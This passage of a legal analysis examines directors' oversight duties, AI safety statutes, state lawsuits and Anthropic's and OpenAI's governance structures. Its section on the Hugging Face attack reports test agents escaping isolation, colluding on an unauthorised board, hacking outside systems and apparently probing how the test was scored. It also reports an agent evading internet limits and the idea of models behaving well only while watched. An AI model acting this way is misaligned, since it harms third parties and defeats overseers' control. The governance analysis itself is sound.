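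The business judgment rule leaves directors free to take commercial risks but not to break the law. This distinction works badly for a new technology whose dangers legislators have not yet addressed, because a company could take an enormous risk with strangers' lives without breaching any safety statute. Delaware judges have not quite ruled out liability for ignoring an extreme business risk. A stockholder could argue that a serious chance of mass death qualifies, but no precedent guarantees that the argument would succeed.

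*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force through the law of negligence, under which a company must pay for harm it causes by unreasonable carelessness. It cites a 1932 case in which a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats at the time had none. By the same logic, a court could compare an AI developer with a published standard even if its competitors ignored the standard too. A company found negligent in this way would be liable to the people it injured, but that finding would not make its directors liable to stockholders, because carelessness by the company does not prove bad faith on its board.

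### Statutes that give boards a law to comply with

New frontier AI legislation in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) partly closes this gap. Once a statute requires a developer to manage catastrophic risk, a board that makes no attempt to check whether the company complies is much more like Blue Bell's board than SolarWinds'.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally evades their control. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must also describe the internal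 governance that ensures the developer follows it.

Under the statute, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law, which makes its safety policy more relevant to a Caremark claim than a voluntary promise was. The developer must also let employees report serious dangers anonymously. It must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it does not have to show a report to a director or officer whom the report accuses. A comparable rule would have made it much harder for Blue Bell's board to stay uninformed.

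The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company with revenue in the tens of billions. A stockholders' suit over the losses that followed a violation might create a larger liability. But the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce the risk of a violation by promising less. Directors worried about liability therefore have some reason to prefer vague commitments.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days. The shorter limit is likely to put more pressure on internal reporting, because staff may have to recognise the incident, establish the basic facts and inform the leadership over a weekend.

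The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Kierans and colleagues explain that this status depends on what a model can do, not on how customers use it. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

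Under the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice, a company should assign oversight of systemic risk to a committee of its supervisory board or another suitable independent body, and give the people managing the risk enough resources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds all five developers that offer such models in Europe, and following the code is the easiest way to show compliance.

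| Measure | What it asks of a company's leadership | Date | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; share employees' warnings with directors quarterly | In force since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
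| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or independent body | Published on 10 July 2025 | None of its own |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor | Signed on 29 September 2026 | None |

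President Trump and the heads of six companies, including all the frontier developers compared here, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the accord would have the companies police themselves. It describes almost exactly the board oversight of safety that Blue Bell and Boeing lacked, and its outside auditor could tell directors about problems that officers had missed or did not want to report. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety committees.

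A company breaks no law by ignoring the accord, so the accord alone does not bring AI risk within the ordinary scope of the oversight duty. Ignoring it could still help a plaintiff. For example, directors whose company promised the president a safety committee but never created one would struggle to claim that they had tried to monitor the risk. A listed company that falsely told investors it was complying could also face a securities suit.

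### The Hugging Face attack as a test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In METR's view, they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

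Under a system that met the concerns in *Marchand*, the board's Safety and Security Committee would have known beforehand which tests gave agents hacking tools and what kept those agents contained. A written rule would have listed events that staff must report to the committee within hours, such as agents leaving their test environment, communicating through an unauthorised channel or crashing a server. The person responsible for safety could have contacted the committee without going through the chief executive, and would have had authority to stop a test until someone had investigated. The reporting rule depends on detection, which failed here. OpenAI's directors could have read about the break-in days before anyone at the company connected it with OpenAI's agents.

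Little is public about what the directors knew. Not For Private Gain emphasised that OpenAI resumed cyber tests three days after agents had crashed an internal server, and this would be the most useful fact for a plaintiff. If the directors learned of the crash and knowingly let the tests continue without better controls, the crash might count as a warning they ignored. If nobody told them, the plaintiff would have to show that the board had made no real effort to be informed. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page critical of the company, states that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on dangerous capabilities, shortly before the incident. It is unclear who was left to warn the board, but other staff may have taken over the team's work.

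On these facts an oversight claim would probably fail. OpenAI had a safety committee, so a judge might well find that its oversight system was imperfect, as at AmSouth, rather than completely absent. The plaintiff would also want to show that the company broke the law. OpenAI might have violated SB 53 if it departed from its published framework, but the attack does not fit neatly into the statute's list of incidents that developers must report. Most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

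After July, the directors can no longer say they had no warning. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models where they used tools. That response would make it hard to argue that the board consciously ignored the danger, even if the controls that allowed a second escape were inadequate.

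California's attorney general announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) formally demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. The FTC enforces consumer protection law, not directors' duties, but its demands could uncover records of who knew what. An oversight suit on behalf of OpenAI Group would have to come from one of its stockholders. OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen the rules under SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, which would give its own board more legal requirements to meet.

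### Liability when nobody would be left to sue

The threat of damages cannot deter a company from risking a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no court would be left to award them. Even a disaster that most people survived could cause more harm than a company or its directors could pay for. Kierans and colleagues see the same gap in nuclear power, where American law caps operators' liability for an accident even though the harm could exceed the cap.

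The oversight duty can still help if smaller incidents come before a catastrophe, since directors can be held liable for ignoring them while the courts are still open. Blue Bell had a warning in 2011, four years before its recall, and Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook repeatedly asked witnesses about the US Army's sanitation complaints, which predated the outbreak (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026)). Boeing had more than four months between its two crashes. AI developers have also had warnings. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

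Reporting small incidents is valuable because even a mediocre system can give the board several chances to learn of a danger. If five incidents precede a catastrophe and each has a one-half probability of reaching the board, the chance that the directors hear of none is 1 in 32. This assumes that the failures to report are independent, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong, because one executive who dislikes bad news can suppress all five reports. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. A board's reporting system can satisfy *Stone* and still have the same fault.

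The duty also depends on incidents being visible. Anthropic warns investors that its models might recognise when they are being tested. If a model did so and behaved well until it could do irreversible damage, even a conscientious board would have no warning to act on. Directors would have to require precautions in advance, which the oversight duty does not oblige them to do.

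## Who can hold directors to their duties

Directors who breach their duties rarely face legal consequences unless someone sues them, and few people have the right to do so. At a corporation, that right belongs to the company and its stockholders, and at a charity, mainly to a state attorney general. People harmed by a model can sue its developer for damages. OpenAI faces more than 30 lawsuits over a single mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. Those suits do not address whether OpenAI's directors served the company or its mission.

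### Suits on the company's behalf

If directors harm a company by neglecting their duties, the claim against them belongs to the company, and the directors normally decide whether the company sues. A derivative suit addresses this conflict of interest by letting a stockholder sue in the company's place. Any damages go to the company, so the stockholder gains only through the value of her shares. Her lawyers usually work for a share of the recovery, which gives them a reason to choose cases with large financial losses.

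Under Delaware law, a stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must have owned stock when the disputed events occurred. She must also first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half the directors could not consider that request impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. Many cases end at this stage, before the court hears any evidence.

Delaware's general rules on derivative suits set no minimum shareholding, as Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, points out. Since 2025, Texas, where SpaceX reincorporated, has let listed companies require plaintiffs to hold up to 3% of the shares. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion of stock.

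A plaintiff must allege specific facts before she can force the company to hand over evidence in the lawsuit, so she often requests company records first. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a stockholder inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Jack Marchand used this right to get the minutes of Blue Bell's board.

### What Delaware changed in 2025

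In March 2025 Delaware's Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) made record requests and some stockholder suits harder. The law firm Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) describes the law as a response to talk of companies leaving the state. SB 21 limits most record requests to formal documents, such as board minutes, papers that directors received and financial statements. Stockholders can now get emails only in exceptional cases, for example if a company kept no minutes.

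The limit on records is the part of SB 21 most likely to affect a claim about AI safety. Minutes would show whether a board had discussed an escaped agent, but not an executive's messages about keeping the escape from the board. A stockholder could still bring a case like Marchand's, which rested on what the minutes left out, but would find it harder to prove that directors had ignored a warning they received informally.

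Most of SB 21 concerns deals in which a director, officer or controlling stockholder has a conflict of interest. Judges used to examine many such deals for fairness. Now a deal is generally protected if informed directors with no stake in it approve it in good faith, or if stockholders with no stake do so. A controlling stockholder who wants to take the company private needs both approvals for this protection. Skadden (2026), another law firm, explains that it shields directors, officers and controlling stockholders from damages and equitable relief, including orders to block a deal.

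Stockholders argued that Delaware's constitution barred the legislature from taking these remedies away from the Court of Chancery. They also objected that the law applied to earlier deals, which it covers unless they were already in litigation by 17 February 2025 (Cooley, 2026). The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both challenges on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*. The ruling covered only the sections on conflicted deals and retroactivity, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), so it did not test the law's limits on access to records.

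SB 21 has not stopped stockholders from suing when their votes are at stake. Meta announced in October 2026 that it would issue non-voting shares, which helps preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. A stockholder soon challenged the plan in the Court of Chancery, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Stockholders would have much less reason to sue over a safety decision that raised Meta's share price.

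### The price of suing over a PBC's balance

Delaware has a stricter rule for suits claiming that a public benefit corporation's directors failed to balance the three interests. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million in stock. The section once covered only derivative suits, as Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) shows. A 2020 amendment extended it to "any action" to enforce the balancing requirement, so a stockholder cannot avoid the threshold by suing in her own name.

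The smallest holding that would allow a suit differs greatly between private and listed companies. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of its 2026 trial against Elon Musk, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The table shows the smallest holding for OpenAI and three hypothetical companies, treating all shares as equally valuable.

| Company | 2% of the shares | Smallest holding that allows a suit |
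| --- | --- | --- |
| Private PBC worth $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| OpenAI Group at $852 billion, unlisted | $17.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Listed PBC worth $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $2 million |
| Listed PBC worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Only very large investors, or a large group acting together, could meet the threshold at OpenAI. Microsoft could, but it invested to make money and is unlikely to complain that the board cared too little about the public. The Foundation also holds enough stock, but it can replace the directors instead.

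Anthropic's threshold fell to $2 million when the company listed in November 2026. At $83 a share, about 24,100 shares are enough. A small pension fund could afford that, and so could an advocacy group that wanted the right to sue over safety. At least for a derivative suit, the group would have to buy its shares before the decision it wished to challenge. Listing has made a suit much easier to bring, but winning one is no easier because section 365(b) still gives directors broad protection.

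Only stockholders can sue under section 367, which rules out the affected public and apparently public officials. Even stockholders may have little information on which to base a suit. A PBC must report to them at least every two years on its progress towards its public benefit, but its board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring success. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group must publish such a report every year.

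### Attorneys general as guardians of a charity

The beneficiaries of a charity are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to defend their own interests in court, so state attorneys general do it for them. They can demand documents and ask a court to recover misused assets or remove directors. Two states have authority over the Foundation: Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates and holds assets. In California, members of the public usually need the attorney general's permission to sue on a charity's behalf, so groups such as Not For Private Gain mostly write to him instead.

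This authority gave both attorneys general leverage in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a PBC. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, explained in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that nonprofit status had made it difficult to raise capital and pay employees in stock. The attorneys general could have asked a court to block a restructuring that shortchanged the charity. Instead, they negotiated conditions and agreed not to object.

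In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, considers the result stronger than earlier proposals, which she says would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. Other experts warned CalMatters that the business could still end up in charge in practice. OpenAI did not answer the outlet's questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent.

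California's memorandum requires the Foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of these changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation;
- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special class of shares;
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

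The attorney general can hire experts to review important transactions and charge the Foundation for the cost. An incomplete notice from OpenAI does not start the 21 days. The memorandum gives him no veto, so if he objects, he has to persuade the Superior Court in San Francisco, which hears disputes under the agreement. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and it sets no fine for a breach.

The attorney general also kept the power to revisit his approval. He agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete and that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. He also reserved all his rights. If evidence showed that OpenAI had withheld something important, he would have grounds to reopen the restructuring.

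Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The attorney general must also receive advance notice of material changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice secured advance notice of significant governance changes as well. But the California memorandum does not require OpenAI to report a planned model release, a safety incident or a decision by the committee to allow the release of a risky model. The attorney general would learn about these by asking at a quarterly meeting or from the news.

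### California's suit against OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used laws that apply to any business. He announced an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in San Francisco on 16 November, in what CNA reports was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

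The suit makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

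According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state appeared to be singling out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

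The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger totals. The other remedies pose a greater threat to OpenAI. The state wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a court order changing how it tests its models. Such an order could improve safety more than damages in a stockholder's suit, because a judge could enforce it before the next accident.

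Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, but he did not accuse their directors of breaching fiduciary duties. He named no director as a defendant, although the state left room to add up to 100 parties later. In June 2026, Florida sued Sam Altman personally, alleging that he and the company had ignored safety warnings and deceived the public (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Altman is a director as well as chief executive, but that case is also about deceptive practices.

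### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Elon Musk brought the best-known private suit over OpenAI's mission. He had helped found the organisation, given it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He accused them of taking his money for a charity and then turning the charity into a business that made them and their investors rich. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

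Musk had no stock in OpenAI and was no longer a director, so he had to rely on his position as a donor. Donors normally cannot enforce a charity's purpose once they have given the money. Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which obliges the recipient to use property for a particular purpose. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that the money had come without conditions and that Musk therefore "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

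Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the Foundation. These remedies would have changed OpenAI's leadership more than anything either attorney general had attempted.

The outcome of the three-week trial in Oakland depended on when Musk should have known of the alleged breach. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, with November 2021 for a third claim. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The Daily Journal reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had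 twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial because the dates were a factual dispute for the jury.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Nor did it need to consider Microsoft's role or OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved improperly by hiring away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

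Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. A separate appeal that his company xAI was pursuing there in July concerned trade secrets. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would struggle, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for that finding (The Daily Record, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

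The case shows that a short time limit for suing works poorly when a mission changes gradually. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, took Microsoft's largest investment up to then in 2023 and became a PBC under a nonprofit in 2025. A donor who had sued over the first step would have struggled to prove much harm, and Musk waited until it was too late. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so he is better placed to challenge gradual changes.

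Musk was also an awkward representative of the public interest, because he owned a competitor. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage the company. But a bad motive does not make a claim wrong, and few people without a commercial interest could afford such a case. The trial also revealed evidence about the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 and about directors' outside investments, which outsiders would otherwise have been unlikely to see.

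### A profitable, lawful and dangerous decision

None of these suits tests the hardest case for enforcement. Suppose a board releases the model from the earlier biological-weapons example to spare stockholders the $9 billion cost of a delay. The release is lawful, and the directors discussed it carefully and have no conflict of interest.

Stockholders of an ordinary corporation would have no loss to recover and could not overcome the business judgment rule. At Anthropic, an advocacy group with $2 million of stock could sue, but it would almost certainly lose under section 365(b). People could sue the company once its model had hurt them.

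OpenAI's directors would be more exposed to legal action. If their minutes recorded the $9 billion as a reason for release, they would have broken the mission-only rule in the company's certificate, and California's attorney general could go to court over it, though he would first have to find out. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little. Directors who recorded only reasons connected with the mission would be very hard to challenge.

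Public nuisance is the most promising tool against such a release, because conduct can be a nuisance even if no statute specifically prohibits it. If the San Francisco court accepts Bonta's theory, some dangerous decisions that now look lawful may turn out to be unlawful. But Bonta is suing over tests that had already gone wrong many times. He would find it harder to stop a release that had not yet hurt anyone, because he would have to prove the danger in advance, largely with evidence the company holds.

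An attorney general also has political reasons to hesitate. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times reports that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The first promise in the memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. Bonta sued anyway, which is good evidence that the money has not kept the state from acting. But he sued after an attack that made headlines around the world, and a quiet decision to accept a risk would put much less pressure on him to act.

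The Foundation and the Trust are better placed to act on such a decision than any of these plaintiffs, because each can remove directors it appointed without proving in court that they breached a duty.

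## Who appoints and removes the directors

Company law gives directors wide discretion, but directors who want to stay on the board have to think about who can remove them. At every frontier developer, very few people hold that power. Founders with extra votes hold it at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, and the directors of a charity hold it at OpenAI. Anthropic divides it between the Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic stock, and the company's seven co-founders.

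### How the Trust came to elect a majority

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. Anthropic later explained that the committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so it used the interval to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. In 2023 it created Class T stock and gave it to the Trust. Morley and colleagues describe the original schedule, under which the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic delayed the transfer of power on purpose because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult, and it wanted time to fix problems with an experimental arrangement.

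The board now has seven seats, and the Trust elects four of the directors. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" them. Delaware's default rule supports this arrangement, because only the class of shares that elects a director can remove that director without cause.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the structure with that of the New York Times. At the Times, a family trust holds nearly all of a class of shares that elects about 70% of the directors, and public shareholders elect the rest. Unlike the Times family, which owns part of the business, Anthropic's trustees gain nothing if the company's value rises.

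If Anthropic's trustees object to a plan, they can try to persuade the directors or replace the four they elect. They cannot order the board to delay a model, and the company does not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The certificate of incorporation entitles them to advance notice of some major actions, but not to a veto.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he told them it could not. His assurance was easier to believe when the Trust could fill at most one of five board seats. Boards normally dismiss a chief executive by simple majority, so unless Anthropic's certificate requires a larger one, the four directors elected by the Trust could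 now dismiss the chief executive over the objections of the other three.

The Trust can lose its majority if one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the certificate in force in early October 2026, before the company listed. At that time stockholders had filled all three of their seats, but the Trust had filled only three of its four, the other having been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The certificate let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he would have decided any vote in which the two groups opposed each other. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, so this weakness came more from delay than from the design.

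### What the founders' share controls

The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus did not include a special share for the founders. Legal 500 compared the seven drafts that the company has released and found that the Trust alone originally held control. A later draft added the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. This share lets the founders elect three directors whom ordinary stockholders would presumably have elected without it. The Trust still elects the other four.

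The Class F share also counts in other general votes, such as a vote on selling the company. A sale normally needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders, so either the Trust-elected directors or the founders could block one.

Anthropic settled who appoints and removes its directors before it sold any shares to the public, so buyers knew the arrangement in advance. Founders who wait until after a listing to strengthen their control are more likely to face a lawsuit. Legal 500 cites the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders tried to do this seven years after its listing and were sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery.

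The seven founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can direct the whole 50.1%. Dario Amodei thus needs the agreement of three others to use the founders' vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say in it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this arrangement with SpaceX, where control is concentrated in Elon Musk.

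A tie is impossible if all seven vote, but if one leaves, the other six can split three against three. In a deadlock, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as all the other shares. For example, if the other votes favour a candidate by 60% to 40%, the founders' 50.1% also divides 60 to 40, and the candidate wins. Ordinary stockholders, including the founders, therefore decide the election.

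The founders can keep this power while owning very little of the company. Each can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the time of the listing without losing any votes, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If all seven did so, they would keep about 34 million shares, worth $2.8 billion at the offering price. They would own roughly 0.25% of the company and still hold 50.1% of the general vote. Fulfilling their non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their stock would not affect their votes.

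The Class F share ends only when most of the founders are gone. Ordinary stockholders will then elect the three directors outside the Trust's control. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. An outsider who bought most of the voting shares still could not win a board majority while the Trust kept its four seats. If the Trust had also lost its power, the outsider would need two annual elections to win four of the seven seats.

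Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock disappears or passes to someone who does not share the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is weak because those provisions let directors decide how much weight to give that purpose.

### Who chooses the trustees and who can overrule them

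Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that took about a year. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither stockholders nor the public can vote a trustee out. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the Trust, Anthropic said the trustees are independent of its management and investors.

The Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees must pursue a stated aim, the same as Anthropic's, instead of looking after named beneficiaries. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a careless trustee, but humanity has no such right here. Instead, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough, although the Trust is supposed to check stockholders' power.

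A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power, but Anthropic did not give the percentages when it announced the Trust in 2023. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most amendments, but it added these "failsafe" provisions because the design was untested.

In the certificate that applied before the listing, loops found no provision for overriding the Trust. Converting the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required its consent and supermajorities of several other classes. He inferred that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

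The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. The employees' votes come from Class E stock. By his account, Anthropic allocates this stock almost entirely according to how many shares each employee has pledged to charity, and the stock expires when the Class F share does.

His reading is plausible, but the cover of the prospectus does not confirm it. The cover limits the founders' 50.1% to general matters and excludes the election of the Trust's directors, so the founders cannot overrule the Trust by themselves. The cover also gives Class E stock a vote "only on certain limited matters" without naming them. A vote to change the Trust would be an obvious reason to create a class of shares with no claim on profits and almost no other use. The word "generally" also implies exceptions to the Trust's authority over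 its directors.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees are accountable to people who work at Anthropic and whose income depends on it. But the founders could not act without the employees. Employees who have pledged their shares to charity may care more about the company's mission than an ordinary investor would, although the charities would benefit from a higher share price.

### Two votes by the numbers

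Suppose a Trust-elected director helps to delay a profitable model, and every stockholder except the Trust, including the founders, wants her removed. They cannot remove her without cause, because the general vote does not apply to her seat. If the five trustees decide by simple majority, three of them can keep her on the board against the wishes of the holders of about 13 billion shares. The same three could also replace her, even if every investor approved of her work.

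If a director has committed serious wrongdoing, however, Delaware's default rule lets all stockholders vote to remove her for cause. Four founders could supply the majority unless Anthropic's certificate provides otherwise, but the Trust would still choose her replacement.

The founders have the advantage in votes on the three board seats that the Trust does not control. Four of the seven founders can replace a director in one of these seats by a vote of 50.1% to 49.9%, even if the other three and every public investor object.

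If the founders wanted to reduce the Trust's seats from four to two, they would have to amend the certificate. Under Delaware law, the board votes on an amendment first. The Trust elects a majority of the board, and those directors could block the change by voting together. Stockholders vote next, and the founders could supply a simple majority themselves. But the amendment would weaken the rights of Class T stock, so that class must approve it in a separate vote. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so the trustees could block the amendment even if the board approved it.

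The failsafe could avoid both obstacles. The table shows how many of the other votes the founders would need at two invented thresholds, assuming they own about 13% of the ordinary shares and vote together.

| Invented threshold | Support needed from other stockholders if the Class F share counts | Support needed if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% of all votes | About 43% | About 71% |
| 85% of all votes | About 66% | About 83% |

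In this example, counting the Class F share helps the founders more than lowering the threshold by ten percentage points does. A high threshold could therefore protect the Trust well against outside investors but much less well against the founders. If employees must also approve, as Mowshowitz's account suggests, the founders would have to win their vote too.

### The early criticism of the Trust

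In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that outsiders could not tell whether the Trust had any real authority. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the threshold for overriding the trustees. If a few large investors could reach that threshold, the Trust would have power only as long as those investors approved of its decisions. This was a reasonable worry because Amazon and Google had recently invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

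One reply distinguished a structure that is ineffective by design from one that looks sound on paper but fails in practice. There was some evidence of the latter. Two of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left by April 2024, and months later the Trust had not replaced them. It had also left a board seat empty. Part of the criticism eased when a schedule became public that would give the Trust three of five board seats by November 2024, but it was still unclear who could override the Trust.

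The 2026 filing confirmed that the Trust's power to elect and remove a majority of directors is written into Anthropic's share structure. A takeover by large investors is also much less likely now, because Amazon and Google, whose stakes The Tech Portal put at more than $100 billion each, receive non-voting Class N shares. An investor who opposes the Trust now has to win over the founders.

That leaves the founders as the main threat to the Trust's independence, which is a different problem from the one Stein-Perlman raised. They have worked together for years and built the company around a stated concern for safety, so they may be less likely than Amazon or Google to weaken the Trust for money. But they manage the company that the Trust is supposed to check. The vacant seat in October 2026 shows that the practical criticism is still partly valid.

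### The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group

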